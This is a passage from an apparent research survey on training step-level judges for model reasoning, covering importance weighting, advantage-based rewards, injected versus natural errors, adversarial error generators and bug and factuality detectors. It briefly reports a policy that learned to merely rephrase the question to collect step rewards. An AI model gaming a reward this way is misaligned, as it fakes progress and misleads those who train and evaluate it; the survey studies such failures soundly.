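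How often such extremes occur depends on how much the policies differ. Suppose the old policy chooses evenly between two kinds of step, and the new one picks the first kind 55% of the time. The ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, with an average square of 1.01. Over 50 independent steps, the average squared weight is 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64, so 1,000 weighted trajectories are about as informative as 610 unweighted ones. If the new policy picks the first kind 80% of the time, the ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, and the average squared weight is 1.36⁵⁰, or about 4.8 million, so 1,000 trajectories provide almost no information. Jiang and Li note that the variance easily grows exponentially with the number of steps.

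A step in a mathematical solution contains many tokens, each with its own ratio. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Jackpot*, found that the divergence between two different language models is often ten times the divergence between a model and a slightly outdated or compressed copy of itself. Small differences can make the ratio spike on rare tokens. When they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on solutions written by one with 1.7 billion, training collapsed without a correction. Capping the weights, a common remedy, still left the larger model well behind one trained on its own solutions. Their own method, which worked better, discards some of the tokens to which the larger model assigns much lower probability than the smaller one does, reweights the rest, and keeps training the smaller model to follow the larger. These experiments trained policies, but the weights for a judge's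 training states have the same form.

Importance weights can also correct the labels without any rollouts from the deployed policy. In the earlier example, six of the completer's eight rollouts from the state after 3 × 12 = 36 subtracted 7 once and reached 29, and two subtracted 7 for every box and reached 15. If the completer's true probabilities for the two choices are 0.75 and 0.25, and the deployed policy's are 0.5 each, then each successful rollout gets a weight of 0.5/0.75, or 2/3, and each failure gets a weight of 0.5/0.25, or 2. The weighted success rate is (6 × 2/3 × 1 + 2 × 2 × 0)/8 = 0.5, which is the deployed policy's success probability.

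This works only if the completer has some chance of making every choice that the deployed policy might make. The developer also needs both models' probabilities, which the provider of a closed model may not supply. For a corrupted solution, the denominator is the probability that the editing process would produce that exact text, which nobody can calculate when the editor is human.

Weighted importance sampling reduces the variance by dividing the estimate by the average weight, but this introduces a small bias. The step-wise version also reduces the variance, by dropping the ratios for steps after a reward, since those steps can't have affected it. This helps little when the only reward is for the final answer.

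### Marginalized weights and doubly robust estimators

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) avoids the long product by estimating the ratio of state-visitation frequencies directly. In chess, for example, many sequences of moves lead to the same position, and weighting that position only requires knowing how often each policy reaches it by any route. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026) point out in *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the ratio doesn't depend on the reward, so one estimate can be used for several rewards. The old data must still include everything the new policy does, and the estimates become unstable where the data include it only rarely. Errors in the estimated ratio are also hard to detect, because training examples don't come with the correct ratio.

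The approach has a more basic problem with text, where a state is the whole prefix and only one sequence of steps leads to it. The state's visitation frequency is the product of the step probabilities, so the marginalized weight equals the ordinary cumulative weight. Merging equivalent prefixes would help, for instance by treating every correct route to "36 pens, 7 to give away" as one state, but someone would have to decide which prefixes are equivalent, and the merged state would hide errors in the earlier text. Short prefixes are less of a problem, since a ratio of 1.1 per step gives a weight of only 1.6 after five steps.

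Doubly robust estimators start from a model's prediction and use the weighted data only to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate in Jiang and Li is

V̂(s) + ρ × (r − R̂(s, a))

where R̂(s, a) is the predicted reward for action a, V̂(s) is the average of those predictions under the target policy, r is the observed reward and ρ is the importance weight. In the pens example, suppose the model correctly predicts success for subtracting 7 once but wrongly gives subtracting it for every box a 20% chance. Under the deployed policy, which makes each choice half the time, the starting prediction is 0.6. The six successes need no correction. The two failures contribute 2 × (0 − 0.2) each, which averages to −0.1 over the eight rollouts and brings the estimate down to 0.5.

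The advantage of the doubly robust estimator is lower variance. If the completer had by chance succeeded seven times and failed once, importance weighting alone would have given an estimate of 0.58, while the doubly robust estimate would have been 0.55.

For longer trajectories, Jiang and Li apply this formula at each step, working back from the end. If the weights are exact, the estimate is unbiased however bad the predictions are, provided the developer fits the prediction model on separate data. If the weights are estimated, the method still works as long as either the weights or the predictions are accurate. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) extends this property to estimated visitation ratios. In Jiang and Li's tests on Mountain Car, a simulated control task of 100 steps, the doubly robust estimator beat importance weighting at all four levels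 of difference between the policies. On a simulated sailing task, weighted importance sampling matched it in two of the four settings.

Jiang and Li also proved a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator when each state contains its whole history, as a prefix does. The limit multiplies squared cumulative weights by the randomness in how the environment responds. Such randomness would be a serious problem for long solutions, but a written solution has none, because the chosen step determines the next state. For a given problem, a perfect prediction model would therefore remove all the variance. But a perfect model of the deployed policy's success probability is the judge that the developer was trying to train. If the model is imperfect, the squared weights multiply its errors.

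| Correction | What it assumes | Difficulty with text prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | known probabilities for both sources; every visited state possible in training | products vary enormously over long solutions |
| Marginalized weights | the same coverage; an accurate estimate of the visitation ratio | each prefix has one history, so the weight is the same product |
| Doubly robust | coverage; accurate weights or accurate predictions | the predictions amount to a judge for the deployed policy |

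### When outcome labels are enough

A label for the final answer involves no completer, so it can't have a label mismatch. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under standard coverage assumptions, the extra data needed with outcome labels instead of step labels grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. This result counters the usual objection that one label per solution gives too little information about individual steps, especially under a new policy that combines steps differently.

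Their method fits a reward for each step so that the rewards along each trajectory add up to its observed total. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in a new policy's estimated average total is at most a constant times

T^(3/2) × √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here T is the number of steps, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, n is the number of trajectories, and C is the largest density ratio over all states and steps. The true reward function has to be among the candidates. If C stays the same, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many trajectories for the same guarantee.

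C compares single steps and not whole trajectories, which is surprising because a learned reward's errors can cancel over a trajectory. The reward could be 0.3 too high on one step and 0.3 too low on the next, and a new policy might take the first step without the second. An example shows why comparing single steps can still be enough. Suppose two routes lead into a state and two lead out, and the old policy uses all four combinations. If the total error is near zero on all four, both routes in must have nearly the same error, and both routes out must have nearly the opposite error. The errors therefore still cancel when the new policy combines the routes in any proportion.

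The argument needs states that several routes share, so prefixes are again a problem, because only one route leads to each prefix. In discussing a method for training language models on preferences, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when each state contains all the earlier text, the step-level ratio is in effect the ratio for the whole trajectory. Outcome labels are still not much worse than step labels in this analysis, but both may need an amount of data that grows exponentially with length.

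The guarantee also covers only average totals. The fitted rewards may put a mistake on the wrong step, which matters if they are used to find where a solution failed. And if a developer freezes the rewards before training a policy on them, the old data must cover every policy that the training might produce. Jia and colleagues can weaken this requirement so that the data need only cover the best policy. They do this by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable model that still fits the data.

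### Which success probabilities make safe rewards

A label mismatch does less harm when the reward is a step's advantage, which is the change in success probability that the step brings. Jia and colleagues proved that when advantages are computed under any fixed policy, however weak, the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest true reward.

For written solutions the proof is short. Let s₀ be the problem alone and s_T the finished solution. Each step earns V^L(s_t) − V^L(s_{t−1}), and when these are added up, everything cancels except the two ends:

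total = V^L(s_T) − V^L(s₀) = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − V^L(s₀)

If the labelling policy solves the pens problem 60% of the time, every correct solution earns a total of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and every wrong one earns −0.6. A different labelling policy would shift both totals by the same amount, so correct solutions would still score higher.

Adding up the success probabilities themselves can reward unnecessary steps. Suppose the labelling policy's chance of success is 0.75 after 3 × 12 = 36 and 1 after the correct answer. The two-step solution scores 1.75. Restating the problem first adds a step that scores 0.6 and raises the total to 2.35, although the solution is no better.

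Rewarding each step with the labelling policy's expected result can favour a worse route even without padding. Jia and colleagues constructed an example with two routes of equal length. The first can earn a reward of 1, but the labelling policy always gets the second step wrong and earns 0. The second route can earn 2/3, and the labelling policy earns 1/2 from it. When the step rewards are expected results, they total 0 + 1 = 1 for the best version of the first route and 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 for the best version of the second, so training leads to the second route and earns 2/3 instead of 1. When the step rewards are advantages, the totals are 1 and 2/3, which equal the routes' true values.

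A learned judge only approximates the advantages, so coverage still matters. The judge's errors cause a loss of at most 2T√C times its root-mean-square error on the training distribution, where C now covers all possible policies. With 10 steps, C = 5 and an error of 0.01, the bound is about 0.45 out of a possible 1. Beam search also benefits less from the cancellation than reinforcement learning does, because it discards prefixes before their totals are complete.

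### Choosing a labelling policy on purpose

If every policy's advantages lead to the same optimum, developers can choose the labelling policy whose labels speed up training most. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that the labelling policy, which they call the prover, should differ from the policy being trained, which they call the base policy. Their score for a step is the base policy's success probability after that step, plus a constant times the prover's advantage.

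Using the base policy as its own prover adds nothing, because standard policy-gradient training already credits each step with the base policy's advantage. The success probability of a very weak or very strong prover hardly changes from step to step, because the weak one fails from almost every state and the strong one succeeds from almost every state.

The best-of-K version of a policy shows the middle ground. If the policy succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Consider a step that raises p from 0.1 to 0.3:

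| Prover | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| the policy itself | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

In a theoretical analysis that assumes exact values, Setlur and colleagues show that a good prover must meet two conditions. Its advantages must vary widely across the steps the base policy might take, and must not contradict the base policy's own advantages too strongly. Neither condition requires the prover to be better than the base policy at solving problems.

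Setlur and colleagues tested this on the MATH dataset with three sizes of Google's open-weight Gemma model. In beam search for the 2-billion-parameter model, a best-of-4 prover beat both best-of-2 and best-of-32. The 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself. Beam search with these scores was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model. In reinforcement learning, the new rewards gave over 6% higher accuracy than outcome rewards and reached the same accuracy with a fifth to a sixth of the samples. When they rewarded steps with a strong prover's success probability instead of its advantage, the trained policy learned only to rephrase the question, much like the padded pens solution.

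The judge's training solutions were also sampled from the prover, so changing the prover changed both the states and the labels. The good result for the 9-billion-parameter prover may therefore be partly due to its solutions as well as its success probabilities. A separate test compared ways of dividing a fixed sampling budget between solutions and rollouts. Collecting more solutions with fewer rollouts from each state worked better when the budget was small, but extra rollouts to reduce label noise helped more when it was large.

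Setlur and colleagues also question whether step correctness is the right target. A policy may have to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on its way to an answer, and rewarding only correct steps could reduce exploration. This argument is about training and doesn't apply when the goal is to find the error in a finished solution.

In the reinforcement learning runs, the base policy overtook its provers within a few updates, but the fixed judges continued to help. The labels stayed valid because they described the prover, which didn't change. However, the base policy's states moved further from the prover's solutions the judge had trained on.

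## Experiments comparing injected errors with errors models make

If an injector produces the same mistakes as the policy, the coverage bound limits how much accuracy a judge can lose when it moves from injected to natural errors. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) built such an injector for tasks simple enough to check every step. It reproduced over 95% of the natural errors they sampled, but models trained on its output still missed many natural errors, and in some settings nearly all.

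### An injector that reproduced natural errors

Wu and colleagues wanted to teach language models to correct themselves without reinforcement learning. They borrowed the idea from self-driving cars, where engineers shift the camera position in the training data and teach the car to steer back into its lane. They fine-tuned three small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, on step-by-step multiplication of four-digit numbers and on 4×4 Sudoku, where each move had to fill a cell that had only one possible number left.

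For each model and task they trained two versions. The control version learned only from correct solutions. For the other version, 80% of the training solutions were correct and the rest contained one to four injected errors at random positions. Each error took up three steps:

1. the wrong step;
2. the words "Ah! I made a mistake";
3. the original correct step.

Wu and colleagues excluded the incorrect step from the training loss, so the model learned to respond to errors without learning to make them.

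The injector was designed after a review of the mistakes that fine-tuned models made. In steps that add numbers, half of the injected errors were wrong carries. The others added a small number to the result or changed one or two of its digits. In Sudoku, half of the injected errors were invalid moves and half filled a cell that still had several possible numbers.

To check coverage, they took 100 multiplication solutions in which the control version had made an error, and drew 10,000 injected errors for each at the step where that error occurred. The injected errors included the exact natural error in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 96.0% for Llama and 99.0% for Gemma. Many of these errors were common in the injector's output. For 70% of Qwen2.5's errors, the injector had a better than 15% chance of producing that exact error.

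In the main test, Wu and colleagues cut off a solution just after its first error and had the trained model continue. They counted the error as recognised if the next step acknowledged a mistake, and as corrected if the step after that was right.

| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
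| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Correction fell more than recognition in the first of these settings, from 99% to 40%. When Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the error a quarter of the time. Training on injected errors also did little to improve final-answer accuracy, raising it by less than 5 points in multiplication. In Sudoku, accuracy rose by about 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama and did not rise for Gemma.

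### Why coverage wasn't enough

Wu and colleagues first suspected that checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it. They added Sudoku because a move is easy to check against the rules, but the gap remained. Changing the sampling temperature or giving the correction steps more weight in training made little difference. They concluded that the models had learned to handle only injected errors, and that natural errors differ because they depend on context.

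A rough calculation suggests how context could matter so much. The control version of Qwen2.5 solved 92% of the seven-step multiplication problems, so it went wrong on only about 1% of steps. Suppose the other version had learned only to compare each written result with its own calculation. It would catch about 99% of randomly placed errors, because it can do nearly all of those steps correctly, but almost no natural errors if its own calculation goes wrong at the same steps.

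Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of natural errors in multiplication, so it had learned more than this shortcut. The fall from 94% to 8% in Sudoku is much closer to what relying on the shortcut would produce. The coverage check couldn't reveal this problem because it began at the steps where natural errors had occurred and didn't measure how rarely random placement reaches those steps. However, Wu and colleagues also tried more complex ways of choosing the positions and got no better results, so placement may not be the whole explanation.

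The model sometimes repeated an error it had just identified as a mistake, which needs a further explanation. Wu and colleagues suggest that it may use separate internal mechanisms to calculate a step and to check it, and may not have learned to use the check to change the calculation. They didn't test this.

The experiment tested self-correction, and a separate judge may do better. The model checking for errors shared a base model and most of its training data with the model that made them, so both probably had trouble with the same steps. A judge built on a different model would often calculate those steps correctly. On the other hand, the natural errors came from the control version rather than the model checking them, and a model may be even worse at catching its own errors than those of a closely related model.

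There was also no version trained on natural errors, so we can't tell whether such training would have closed the gap. The coverage check used only multiplication, although the steepest reported fall was in Sudoku. Every test solution contained an error, so the recognition rates don't measure false alarms.

### Planted errors in other tests

A similar gap appears when the checker is separate from the model that made the error. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) examines a score used to decide whether to withhold a model's answers to database questions. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. When an error changed the query, they ran the new query and had the model rewrite its answer to match the result.

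The score withheld 70% to 90% of the planted errors that a language-model judge was supposed to catch, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model produced itself. That is not much higher than the share of unaltered correct answers it withheld, which was between a third and two-fifths. This comparison measures how easily a fixed set of checks detects the two kinds of error, not which kind makes better training data.

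Bourigault (2026), in *World Models in Words*, trained a model to describe the initial state, the change, the resulting state and the answer for a physics diagram. Each training pair contained a valid description and a copy with a single violation, such as a reversed force. After this training, the model gave correct answers with physically invalid descriptions 41% less often. Training on injected violations can therefore reduce a model's natural errors, but this model wrote the descriptions itself, so the result doesn't show how well a separate judge would detect such errors.

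### Synthetic training data that helped

Training on injected errors can still improve a judge's choices among naturally flawed solutions. The best-controlled example here is *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, which uses a symbolic prover to recompute every step after the injected error. In a typical error, the premises are that exactly one of two statements is true and that the first is false, but the conclusion is that the second is also false. Three confusions of this type, between "and", "or" and "exactly one", account for 54% of the 20,000 training examples.

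The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as judges on this data. Each judge chose among eight solutions that its base model had written for problems from seven logic benchmarks, so the errors in the test were the model's own, not injected. With Llama, average accuracy was 52.8% for the model before fine-tuning, 57.5% for the best judge trained on other data and 59.1% for the judge trained on this data. With Qwen, the figures were 56.7%, 61.0% and 61.5%.

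The advantage over other training data was therefore small, especially for Qwen. The Qwen judge clearly beat majority voting, which scored 54.0%. The Llama comparison with voting is unreliable because one benchmark has an impossible result, in which the reported accuracy of voting is higher than the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the eight.

The Llama judge also improved on mathematics, which its training data didn't contain. Its F1 score on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people marked the first error, rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. These scores are still very low. The experiments didn't include a judge trained on the same errors without recomputed steps, so they can't show how much recomputing the steps contributed.

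FoVer, the method in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, uses natural errors, so its results are not evidence about injected errors. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B wrote the formal solutions, including the mistakes, and the checkers Z3 and Isabelle supplied the labels. The dataset has 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong.

Its states do differ from those the judges later scored, because the training solutions use formal notation and the test solutions ordinary language. The same two models wrote both. The researchers compared each judge with its base model before fine-tuning, using the accuracy of the solution chosen from seven candidates:

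| Judge | Logic | Mathematics | Inference between sentences | BIG-Bench Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 48.9% | 53.0% | 47.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama, after | 50.6% | 54.7% | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Qwen, before | 54.2% | 64.8% | 58.4% | 69.7% |
| Qwen, after | 56.6% | 66.2% | 58.4% | 70.7% |

The largest gains came on tasks unlike the training data, and only for Llama. On the last two groups of tasks, Llama judges trained on mathematics with Monte Carlo labels reached at most 52.2% and 77.2%. With FoVer, the Llama judge became slightly worse at choosing solutions on the MATH benchmark, and it could be too strict. When a solution rounded 5.444… to 5.44 without harming the answer, the judge's score for that step fell from 1.00 to 0.68.

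The two datasets also give opposite labels to a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake, such as "3 × 5 = 15" in the pens problem. FoVer's checkers take the earlier results as given, so they mark such a step correct, while the counterfactual data mark every step after the first error as wrong. Two judges could therefore disagree about the same visited state even if each had learned its training labels correctly.

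### Training an adversary to write the errors

A judge can learn the habits of a fixed injector. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, therefore replaced it with a generator that learns which errors the judge misses. The generator takes a correct step from a reference solution in the MATH dataset and rewrites it, and the judge marks the new step correct or incorrect. Both models start from Llama-3.1-8B, and they receive these payoffs:

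| Rewritten step | Judge's verdict | Generator's payoff | Judge's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | correct | +1 | −1 |
| wrong | incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| still correct | correct | −1 | +1 |
| still correct | incorrect | −1 | −1 |

The generator is rewarded only for a real error that the judge accepts. Training alternates between the two models, updating one five times while the other stays fixed. Half of the judge's examples are correct reference steps, and the other half are errors from the current generator and its earlier versions. Including the earlier versions keeps the judge from forgetting errors it has learned to catch.

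An automatic procedure, which Juneja and colleagues call a correctness oracle, determines whether the rewritten step is wrong. It accepts only steps that resemble the reference step: half to twice its length, moderately to highly similar in meaning, and with an edit distance of at most 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then compares the two steps using symbolic algebra and numerical evaluation, and checks for faults such as division by zero or inconsistent units. These rules favour subtle errors but exclude mistakes that take the solution in a new direction. They could also mark a valid step as wrong because it calculates something different from the reference step.

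The generator's errors became less obvious during training. One problem involves a die with faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The question is how likely a 2 is on the second roll. After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000, it worked out both cases correctly but took their plain average, 1/4. The two cases aren't equally likely, and the correct answer is 2/9. This later example shares so little text with the reference step that it shouldn't pass the edit-distance limit, so the filter may have been looser in practice than the paper describes.

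Juneja and colleagues used the judge to guide four larger models on five sets of problems, with up to five attempts at each step. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest competing judge, which was trained on data from a tree search. At least one of their averages is wrong, because it implies a gap of 12.6 points for Gemma-3-27B when the two judges differ by no more than 6.4 points on any of the five sets. A simple average of the separate scores gives a gain of about 2.3 points.

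On MATH500, the set closest to the training data, the new judge was level or slightly behind for every model, but it was ahead on most of the other sets. When used as a reward in reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-12B, however, it raised MATH500 accuracy to 86.8%, compared with 83.0% for the tree-search judge and 80.0% for rewards based only on final answers.

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar game but a different test of correctness. Its generator and critic both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The generator first learned from pairs of correct and incorrect steps in PRM800K, so its initial examples were natural errors that people had labelled. It then rewrote single steps in solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The critic received the problem, the earlier steps and the rewritten step, and wrote a short critique ending in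 a verdict.

A rewritten step counted as an error only if the model that wrote the original solution succeeded in at least 75% of its attempts from the correct step and in none from the rewritten one. The generator received a reward of +1 if the critic missed the error, and −1 if the critic caught it or the step did not count as an error. This test allows errors that look nothing like the reference step. It also excludes errors from which the solving model can recover, so the error labels depend on that model's abilities, as Monte Carlo labels do.

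Chen and colleagues tested the critic on equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps from three sets of human-labelled model solutions. The critic had learned from PRM800K before the game.

| Judge | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPC before the game | 70.8% | 71.0% | 54.9% |
| SPC after two rounds | 77.7% | 75.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 69.7% | 73.6% | 58.5% |

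The gains on natural errors are considerable, but the DeltaBench average obscures a drop in error detection. DeltaBench contains long solutions by reasoning models, whereas the game used short ones. On DeltaBench, the critic's acceptance of correct steps rose from 45.9% to 68.2%, while its detection of errors fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. The game had made the critic more likely to accept steps in long solutions, whether or not they were correct.

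### Whether an adversary's errors resemble a policy's

Neither game gives the generator extra reward for errors that a deployed policy would make. Suppose a judge misses two kinds of error, one that appears in 5% of the policy's solutions and one that never does. The generator earns +1 for either, so it will concentrate on whichever is easier to produce. Regularisation keeps both generators close to their starting models, which limits how strange the errors can be but doesn't match them to any particular policy.

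The failures Juneja and colleagues describe fit this concern. Their judge accepted a solution by GPT-OSS-120B that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms don't alternate. It also missed a use of Jensen's inequality outside the range where the function is concave. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their 8-billion-parameter generator struggles to write errors about the conditions of a theorem. If so, the judge had little chance to learn about a kind of mistake that the larger policy makes.

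A larger generator may reduce the problem. When Juneja and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter models with 13-billion-parameter ones, enlarging the generator raised accuracy more than enlarging the judge. They suggest that the larger generator exposes the judge to a wider range of errors. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues measured how many of a policy's natural errors their generators reproduce, as Wu and colleagues did for their injector. The improvements on natural solutions show that the adversaries' errors overlap with useful ones, but we don't know by how much, or whether the same number of labelled natural errors would have worked better.

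### Which features of an injected error matter

An injected error needs to be plausible in context, but language models are often poor at writing plausible errors on request. When Wu and colleagues asked them to, the models often wrote that they were making a mistake or produced errors that looked unnatural. This may help explain why VersaPRM did not gain significantly from its carefully prompted false steps. Plausible wording isn't enough, though, since Wu and colleagues' own injector reproduced natural errors digit for digit.

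The evidence for consistent continuations is weaker than their intuitive appeal suggests. Recomputing the steps after an injected error removes one clue for judges that read the whole solution. But Wu and colleagues cut off their solutions right after the error, so there was no continuation, consistent or not, and natural errors were still much harder to recognise than injected ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* rewrote its database answers to agree with the injected errors and still found a large gap between the two kinds of error.

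Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how the difficulty of errors affects training. After the first round of their game, the new generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time. Adding data from this pairing lowered the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench from 76.8% to 72.0%, a drop they tentatively attribute to overfitting. When they instead paired the new generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time, training on the data from both rounds raised accuracy to 77.7%. Errors that the judge already catches seem to add little, and too many of them may do harm.

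How hard an error is to catch also depends on context. A wrong sum is easy to catch if the judge can do the addition but hard if it would make the same mistake. Injecting errors at random steps mostly produces easy cases. A developer could instead sample the policy repeatedly at each step and insert errors only where it sometimes fails, using the wrong steps it wrote. This would bring the data much closer to the states the policy visits, but the developer would have to identify the wrong steps. Wu and colleagues point out that this requires an efficient and accurate verifier, such as a well-trained step-level judge.

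## The same comparison in code, summaries and robot control

In some fields, natural errors can be labeled without a well-trained judge. When a programmer fixes a bug, the project's history keeps both the faulty line and the repair. People can find unsupported claims in a summary by checking the source article, and anyone watching a robot can see it drop a cup. Researchers in these fields have trained judges on good outputs they had corrupted, then tested the judges on real failures. The earliest of these tests are older than PRM800K.

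### Bug detectors

Early machine-learned bug detectors trained on correct programs with injected mistakes. They often scored above 90% on tests built the same way, but fewer than 10% of their warnings about real software were right. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, separated two causes. They fine-tuned CuBERT, a small language model for code, to recognise functions that use the wrong variable. Half of the training functions were correct and half contained a random injected bug. The classifier was almost perfect on new functions of the same kind. He and colleagues then changed the test in two steps:

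1. They replaced the injected bugs with real ones from GitHub. Recall, the share of bugs the classifier finds, fell by 56%. Precision, the share of its warnings that are right, fell by only 7%.
2. They added a large amount of correct code, because real bugs are rare. Precision fell to 3%.

The unfamiliar bugs therefore mainly reduced recall, while precision collapsed mostly because bugs were rare. Figures for a similar detector show the effect of rarity. It reached 35.4% recall and 3.4% precision on a test set of 336 faulty functions and 61,539 correct ones, so it must have flagged about 119 of the faulty functions and 3,350 (5.4%) of the correct ones. On a test set with equal numbers of faulty and correct functions, its precision would have been 87%.

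The same problem arises for step-level judges when a policy gets most steps right. If a judge wrongly flags 5.4% of correct steps and its errors are independent, it has a 67% chance of flagging at least one step in a correct 20-step solution.

To fix both problems, He and colleagues trained in two stages. For the wrong-variable bugs, the first stage used 147,409 injected bugs and as many correct functions. The second used only 626 real bugs, along with 118,888 correct functions. They also tested versions that left out a stage, merged the two stages, or used injected bugs in both.

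| Training data | Wrong variable: precision / recall | Wrong operator: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs, balanced | 3.4% / 35.4% | 9.7% / 49.1% |
| Real bugs, mostly correct code | 0% / 0% | 47.7% / 25.9% |
| Both sets merged | 5.7% / 24.1% | 13.0% / 41.6% |
| Injected bugs, then injected bugs with mostly correct code | 35.6% / 6.3% | 26.9% / 5.9% |
| Injected bugs, then real bugs with mostly correct code | 64.8% / 13.7% | 52.3% / 44.0% |

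The last two rows are the cleanest comparison of synthetic and natural errors, because only the origin of the second-stage bugs differed. Both versions trained on the same amount of code with the same proportion of bugs. Training on real bugs nearly doubled precision and also raised recall, by a factor of more than seven for wrong operators. Training on injected bugs first was still useful, since without it the detector for wrong variables never issued a warning. Merging the two sets worked poorly because the injected bugs vastly outnumbered the real ones.

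The real bugs were all of kinds that the injection rules could produce, because He and colleagues had used those rules to find them in the projects' histories. The real bugs differed from the injected ones in how often each kind occurred and in what code. Wu and colleagues' injector for arithmetic had the same limitation.

He and colleagues also tried BugLab, a system in which a bug selector learns alongside the detector, much like the adversarial generators for mathematics. A detector trained only on BugLab's bugs had a precision of 1.2% for wrong variables and 3.1% for wrong operators, slightly worse than the same model trained on random bugs. After a second stage of training on real bugs, however, the BugLab detector found 32.2% of the wrong operators, compared with 11.8% for the detector that started from random bugs.

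These detectors were small models, and even the best one missed 86% of the real wrong-variable bugs, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current judges. The training recipe is more likely to apply to them. A developer with many injected errors and a few hundred labelled natural ones could train on the injected errors first, then on the natural ones, with errors appearing in that final stage about as often as the policy makes them.

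### Bugs that people planted

Later work used much larger models and more careful injection. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model from OpenAI that writes comments on ChatGPT's code. Contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's answers and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They were also asked to check that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the rankings supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Apart from the inserted bug, the code was ChatGPT's own, so most of each training state was on-policy.

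McAleese and colleagues tested the critic on held-out inserted bugs and on bugs contractors had already found in ChatGPT's unaltered answers. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the injected errors were the easier ones to catch.

Even so, the version of CriticGPT trained only with reinforcement learning improved more over ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on naturally occurring ones. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Juneja and colleagues' judge may have missed misapplied theorems for a similar reason.

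The training still helped with natural bugs despite this narrowing. The critic found more of them and made fewer false claims than a version of ChatGPT given a similar amount of training. Searching over longer critiques and scoring them with the reward model improved results on both kinds of bug. Contractors preferred the resulting critiques of naturally flawed code to ChatGPT's in 63% of comparisons.

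McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without any inserted bugs. These critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, according to automated grading by GPT-4. This is probably because the reward model learned from noisier rankings, since contractors agreed less often about which critique was better when nobody had told them what the bug was. In this case, reliable labels on altered code produced better critics than unreliable labels on unaltered ChatGPT code. Inserted errors lose much of this advantage in domains where a formal checker can label natural errors, as Lean does for proofs.

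The natural bugs in the test were ones a person had already caught, so the results don't extend to subtler mistakes. In a separate experiment, contractors saw two solutions to a competition problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had to pick the working one. An early GPT-4-sized critic gave them no significant help. This task is close to best-of-N selection on hard problems, and finding a correct solution had taken many samples.

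### Errors that depend on the summariser

Factuality judges decide whether an article supports everything in its summary. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) trained these judges on two kinds of synthetic error. For the first, a program edited good summaries by swapping names, numbers or pronouns, negating sentences, or adding noise. For the second, a model paraphrased good summaries, and they took its tenth-best paraphrase and treated any new information as unsupported.

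The judges scored above 90% on held-out synthetic errors. Goyal and Durrett then tested them on human-labelled, model-written summaries of news articles from CNN/Daily Mail and the BBC dataset XSum. Random guessing would score 50%. The ranges cover three types of judge.

| Training data | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Edited summaries | 72.3–76.7% | 50.9–53.6% |
| Paraphrased summaries | 64.4–72.1% | 51.6–54.2% |
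| 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries | at most 55.9% | 65.6–78.7% |

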